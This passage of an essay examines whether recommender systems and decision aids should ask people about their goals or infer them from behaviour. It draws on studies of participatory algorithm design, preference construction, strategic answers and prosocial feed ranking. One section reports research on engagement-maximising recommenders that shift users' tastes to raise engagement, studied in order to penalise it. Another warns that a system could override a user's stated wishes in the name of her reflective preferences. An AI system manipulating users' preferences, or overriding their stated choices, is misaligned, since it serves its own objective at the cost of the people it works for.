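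The Pittsburgh project falls somewhere in the middle of Ekstrand's scale. Participants' answers went directly into the algorithm, and participants also set each group's share of the vote, which is much more than consultation. But the researchers selected the final factors and chose the voting rule, and the three employees had about 15 votes each while each recipient organisation had 3. It would be unfair to call the process a sham, because the participants themselves had wanted the staff to have the most influence. Still, it shows that people can take part in a process and leave most of the power with those who already had it.

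### Voting in one's absence

A decision aid leaves the choice to the patient, whereas *WeBuildAI* builds a model that chooses on the participant's behalf. A process meant to give people a voice therefore also automates their judgement. A pantry director who compared 50 pairs of imaginary recipients won't see the hundreds that her model ranks for each donation. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out before the session in which the others checked their models against new cases, but *WeBuildAI* still counted the votes of those eight people's models on every delivery in the test.

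There is a good case for letting a fitted model vote on a person's behalf. Few people would want to vote on a hundred deliveries a day, and a model that predicts someone's choices correctly five times out of six gives them more influence than not being consulted at all. People delegate to elected representatives on worse terms. But representatives can notice that circumstances have changed, whereas a fitted model applies the old weights until someone updates it. Lee and colleagues considered letting people revise their models at any time, but this would help only those who remembered to do it.

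*Beyond Predictions* (2025) takes the idea further by proposing a way to "simulate a participatory decision process" for new cases from preferences that people expressed earlier. It works best with real people's input, but it could also run on a designer's guesses, because the mathematics doesn't depend on where the preferences came from. In medicine, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) cites a proposal for a "personalized patient preference predictor" that would help decide for patients who can't decide for themselves. If Ben were unconscious, such a model might do better than a doctor who had never met him. But if he is awake, the hospital should ask him again, because his wife may have moved into a nursing home since he last answered, and he may no longer rate the burden of three months off his feet as a 5.

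## Should systems ask, and what makes participation informed?

A hospital could have three reasons for asking Ben again about his knee. His answer should count because he has authority over his own goals. He also has information that no record contains, such as where his wife now lives. And answering may help him form a goal, because he may never have thought about what he wants from the next ten years. Arguments for asking often fail to distinguish these reasons, although an objection that refutes one may not affect the other two.

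### What behaviour leaves out

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argued that designers of recommender systems had come to rely too much on what people do and too little on what they say. They conceded that behaviour is plentiful and predicts future behaviour very well. But behaviour can't show whether a recommender helps people live as they want to or reinforces habits they would like to lose. Their example came from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's main measure was whether people watched films, which couldn't distinguish viewers who valued the service from those who were addicted to it.

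Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when a person says one thing and does another. She may misunderstand her own desires, in which case a system that ignores her words and follows her behaviour will recommend well. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour, in which case the same system will make that behaviour harder to change. There are other explanations. For example, the nurse may be content with baking contests after work and still want the documentary on a Sunday.

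Past behaviour is least useful as a guide when someone wants to change. Ekstrand and Willemsen describe a recommender that orders energy-saving measures by difficulty, so that it can suggest one each person can manage. Turning off the lights ranks as much easier than buying an efficient washing machine. A system that only repeated what people already do would suggest neither to somebody who leaves the lights on. The woman learning Portuguese similarly needs videos ordered by difficulty and a system that records her goal.

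All this supports the claim about information, which will weaken as models get better at inferring goals. The claim about authority doesn't depend on accuracy. Even if a model could predict Ben's answer perfectly, he could reasonably object to learning about his operation from an appointment letter. Ekstrand and Willemsen point out that a choice to maximise sales or clicks already expresses somebody's values, so designers can't avoid choosing whose values to use.

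The claim about forming goals also holds even if prediction is perfect, because Ben does no thinking if the hospital gets his answer from a model. Trials of decision aids partly support this claim, since the aids made patients surer of their own values, though they had no clear effect on regret.

### The burden of answering

Most people ignore questions like MovieLens's prompts and don't adjust the controls on their feeds. Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, attribute this to the mental effort of creating and managing detailed settings. They want recommenders that serve people's values equally well with less supervision.

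One of their proposals is a monthly summary of how a person divided her time between topics such as politics, sport, entertainment and education. She would choose the division she preferred, and the system would steer towards it. If the summary showed 50% politics and 5% education, she might ask for 20% and 35%. She would make one decision a month about the mix of the whole feed, which Pilot's users had no way to specify.

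The burden of answering is a good reason to ask seldom and only about things that matter, but it doesn't justify assuming that people who don't answer want engagement. People who never open a settings page haven't agreed to the platform's default goal, which still needs a justification. They may be happy to leave the choice to the platform, and their authority over their own goals includes the right to delegate that choice. But they can decide to delegate it only if they know there is a choice to make.

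### What a person would want after thinking

Vendrov and Nixon also want recommenders to serve a person's "extrapolated volition", meaning what she would want if she had more information and more time to deliberate. This standard is close to a reflective preference, and it is attractive because it would account for a smoker's wish to quit and wouldn't treat a hasty survey answer as final.

The deliberation never takes place, so someone has to predict its result, and the prediction depends on which information the imagined person receives and how long she thinks. Suppose a model predicts that the nurse would choose the documentary after an hour's reflection, but she says she wants the baking contest. Under the standard, the designer can attribute her reply to tiredness or lack of information and keep the documentary at the top. Nothing she says has to count against the prediction. The system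 then automates her judgement while claiming to follow her considered wishes, which makes it harder to argue with than a feed openly designed to maximise clicks.

Vendrov and Nixon don't recommend that. Their examples include letting people describe long-term goals in their own words, and they warn that a system able to serve those goals could also become deeply involved in people's lives for other purposes. But the danger is in the standard itself, and a designer could limit it in two ways. The system could present its prediction as a suggestion that the nurse can reject, and her rejection would be final. The designer could also test the predictions, since nobody can otherwise tell whether they are accurate or reflect the designer's own idea of good taste. This would mean giving a sample of users the information and the hour, then comparing their decisions with the model's predictions.

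### Preferences that the question creates

A more basic objection is that people may have no settled preference to find. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment that he and fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and reported in 1973. Gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
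|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

When the gamblers chose between the two bets, they picked each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so. This is probably because naming a price draws attention to the amount of money at stake, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

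This inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a gambler prices the riskier bet at 10 chips and the safer one at 8, but prefers the safer one. An experimenter sells her the riskier bet for 10, lets her swap it for the safer one, and buys that back for 8. She has lost 2 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Some people in an earlier study stuck to answers that would allow this.

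The economists Grether and Plott ran experiments to discredit the result but found it again. Later researchers made it disappear, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present in a survey in a feed.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In one study, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. The employee of the Pittsburgh food charity whose written rules conflicted with her own choices is a similar case.

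This evidence weakens the claim about information, because a platform can't just look up a preference that depends on the wording of the question. But it doesn't favour behaviour over asking, because a click is also an answer to a question the platform has set, namely which of these posts to open now. Nor does every goal depend on wording. Slovic limits the conclusion to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The platform's question didn't create the learner's wish to speak Portuguese, though the wording of a question about how much of her feed to devote to it might well influence the number she gives.

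The evidence comes close to supporting the claim about forming goals, because if people work out what they want while answering, a good question can help them do it well. Slovic quotes a proposal he made with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory that people who design surveys about environmental values should act as architects who build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. He also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry that a doctor who explains the options is helping to construct the patient's preferences. MacLean thought the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes more conversation than usual.

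One practical answer is to ask people in two ways and show them where their answers conflict, as the researchers did in Pittsburgh. A single interview can produce a result the person dislikes. Popowski and colleagues found that people had stronger reactions, both positive and negative, to feeds built from interviews than to feeds built from written advice.

### Preferences that the system creates

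A recommender can influence people before it asks them anything. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines systems trained to maximise long-term engagement. Such a system can raise engagement by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because there is more content for those tastes or because people who have them click more predictably. If the system later asks these people whether they like their feeds, they may sincerely say yes.

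Carroll and his co-authors propose to estimate these changes before a company releases a new recommender. They train a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would develop under the new system. Then they compare the result with a "safe shift", a change they have no particular reason to worry about. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that would follow if the feed were random, which roughly stands for having no recommender. The distance between the two is a sum over everything a person chooses:

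distance = sum of (value by her new preferences − value by her safe-shift preferences)

They tested this on simulated users, with the following results.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' starting preferences | Value by preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| The same, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

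The long-term system got the most engagement, but it did so with content that users would initially have considered slightly worse than worthless. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which would matter to most companies.

The simulation shows only that the incentive can work, because the researchers deliberately built an environment that rewarded changing people's preferences. They say that nobody has yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives some evidence of influence on real users, since people who switched to the algorithm began to follow different accounts.

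Distance from old preferences is also a crude measure of harm. Suppose that over a year the value the learner gives a difficult Brazilian film rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and her liking for celebrity quarrels rises by the same amount. Each change adds 0.8 to the distance, but she wanted the first and may regret the second. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they don't want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed.

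Asking can help here if it happens early enough. Before it starts recommending, a platform could ask the learner how she would like her tastes to change and record her answer, then ask her from time to time whether the change still seems right. Her first answer would reflect whatever she had watched before, but the new system wouldn't have influenced it, whereas her clicks all come after that influence has begun.

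### Strategic answers and private facts

People who know that their answers count may change them to influence the result. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with 750 people and a music player they had built. They promised half the participants personal recommendations at the end. Everyone listened as usual for one session, then received one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time.

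The promise of recommendations also changed people's behaviour, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please the researchers. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported making similar changes in their behaviour on real platforms. Some kept several accounts for different moods, browsed privately, or ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them.

Strategic behaviour is usually an objection to asking users what they want, but the participants were adjusting their likes and listening times, which platforms treat as revealed preference. Someone who skips a song she enjoys, to avoid twenty more like it, is making a request in the only way the system allows. If she could type "this one, but not often", the platform would have a more accurate record of her taste. When a feed affects only her, she has little reason to mislead a system that does what she asks.

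Strategic answers are a problem when they affect how a system treats other people. The baker has good reason to exaggerate how much his shop matters to the town, and a pantry could exaggerate its needs. A bank or a charity should check such claims where it can, and use answers about goals to set general policy rather than to decide the applicant's own case.

Asking users for their goals can also expose private facts. A request for no more posts about pregnancy may reveal a miscarriage, and on Threads such a request would be public. Inferring goals raises privacy problems too. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a platform that could infer that someone may have a disease. An early warning might help her, but respecting her privacy may mean not trying to find out. A person who types a request at least knows what she has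 disclosed, but she may never learn what a model has inferred about her. That favours asking, provided the platform lets her delete the request and doesn't pass it to advertisers.

### When other people have a stake

A reader's feed can affect people who never see it, so her goals alone don't settle what it should show. If it makes her despise the other party's voters, some of the harm falls on them. Asking her what she wants won't measure that harm, and could increase it. When Milli and colleagues simulated timelines based on stated preferences, the timelines contained fewer posts from the other side.

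In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested rankings designed to improve relations between groups. Their browser extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, Reddit and X were about to show on a computer and sent them to a server that could reorder, remove or add posts. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

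| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value |
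| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics |

Averaged over all five, the rankings reduced affective polarisation (warmth towards one's own party combined with dislike of the other) by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. People became warmer towards the other side, which is clearly an improvement, and cooler towards their own, which is not clearly one.

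The effect is tiny, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming. The result passed the usual 5% threshold, but the team had ten main outcomes, so chance alone would fairly often produce a result like that in one of them. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and two similar experiments had found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points. Stray and his co-authors expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also reach phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to post differently, which is plausible but untested.

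Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. The subtitle's claim of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" therefore fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The ranking that moved down toxic posts reduced polarisation by 0.042 with no clear loss of enjoyment, so reducing polarisation needn't make the platforms less enjoyable. The team found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

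None of the participants had asked for a feed that would make them less hostile. They had agreed to take part in a study but didn't know which ranking they were getting. A platform that made the same change for everybody wouldn't have even that consent. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, and say they aim to make conflict constructive rather than remove it.

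Engagement ranking also pursues an aim that users didn't choose, and this is a common defence of ranking posts for a social aim. It shows that engagement ranking needs a justification too, but not that any other aim is acceptable. A social aim is easier to justify when it protects other people than when it is meant to improve the reader. It also matters whether the platform announces the aim, lets people leave the ranking, and answers to somebody outside the company for the choice. Moving insults down the page fairly clearly protects other people, and newspaper editors have long done something similar with readers' letters. Challenging Stereotypes is harder to defend as a default, because it selects posts for the beliefs they are likely to change.

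Even the insult filter has a political drawback. Vendrov and Nixon warned in 2019 that a system that suppresses anger would also suppress justified anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. The more successful of the two reordering schemes ranked posts expressing moral outrage lower, and people protesting a real injustice may have little else to post. A company that can reduce the outrage users see can also increase it, or reduce it only when it is directed at the company.

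The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* announces a plan that would avoid most of these problems. Members of the team are building open-source tools that will let Bluesky users choose prosocial feeds or create their own, so nobody would get such a feed without wanting it. But the people who choose one may be those who were least hostile to begin with.

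### Four conditions

The phrase "informed participation" goes back at least to a 1994 essay by Brown, Duguid and Haviland, *Toward Informed Participation: Six Scenarios in Search of Democracy in the Information Age*. The computer scientist Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues at the University of Colorado later adopted it for software design. In *Seeding, Evolutionary Growth, and Reseeding*, Fischer and Ostwald (2002) use it to describe shared design in which people from all walks of life gradually take ownership of a problem and help solve it. They contrast this with treating people as consumers of information that others have prepared.

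Their example of a system that excludes such participation is the game SimCity. A player who wants to reduce crime can only build more police stations, because the designers thought of no other way. She can't find out whether better social services would work, so the game is of little use to real planners.

Fischer and Ostwald set a high standard for informed participation, which they consider impossible in a community where most members see themselves as consumers. Their own students fell short of that standard in a university course meant to build shared knowledge. The students rarely linked related entries and mostly left their contributions untitled. Hardly anyone will put more work into a video app. But a person can take an informed part in setting a system's goals without helping to design it, if four weaker conditions hold.

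A user needs to know what the system optimises. Otherwise she may think a question is about what is good for her when it is about whether she will return to the platform, and she can't guard against a system that is changing her tastes.

She also needs to see what her answer changes. Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out that a button that does nothing can still make people feel in control. In Meta's test of Shape Your Feed, people pressed the new buttons just as readily when their answers didn't rerank anything.

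She has to be able to revise her answer, because the wording of the question may have produced it and because circumstances change, as Ben's did. The system therefore has to keep the answer where she can find it, in a form she can read.

Finally, she needs a real alternative, including the option to decline to answer without losing anything else. If every option serves the platform's aim, she is only choosing how to serve it.

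| Condition | Survey-trained feed | Typed-request feed | Patient decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the system optimises | Rarely: the question doesn't reveal the weight of the answer | Partly: she knows her request, but not its weight against engagement | Mostly: the aid sets out benefits and harms, though its makers chose which |
| Sees what an answer changes | No: one answer among thousands trains a model | Partly: the feed changes, but other causes change it too | Usually: she can compare the options with what she values |
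| Can revise the answer | No: she can only answer a later survey | Yes on some platforms, but some requests expire | Yes, until treatment starts |
| Has a real alternative | Limited: in the EU, a feed without profiling on the largest platforms | Limited: much the same, or the ordinary feed | Usually: another treatment, waiting, or leaving it to the doctor |

The decision aid does best partly because its task is easier. It concerns one decision, the patient has a strong reason to think about it, and a clinician can answer questions. A feed that takes typed requests could come closer to it if the platform showed the learner two versions of her feed, with and without her request, and let her set how much the request counts. Bonsai already gives its users something like that control over weighting.

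Better explanations alone can't make a survey-trained feed meet all four conditions. Facebook could tell viewers that their answers train a model and publish the weight given to its predictions, but viewers still couldn't see any effect from a single answer. The survey is therefore similar to an opinion poll, which can be well worth running but doesn't let respondents set the policy.
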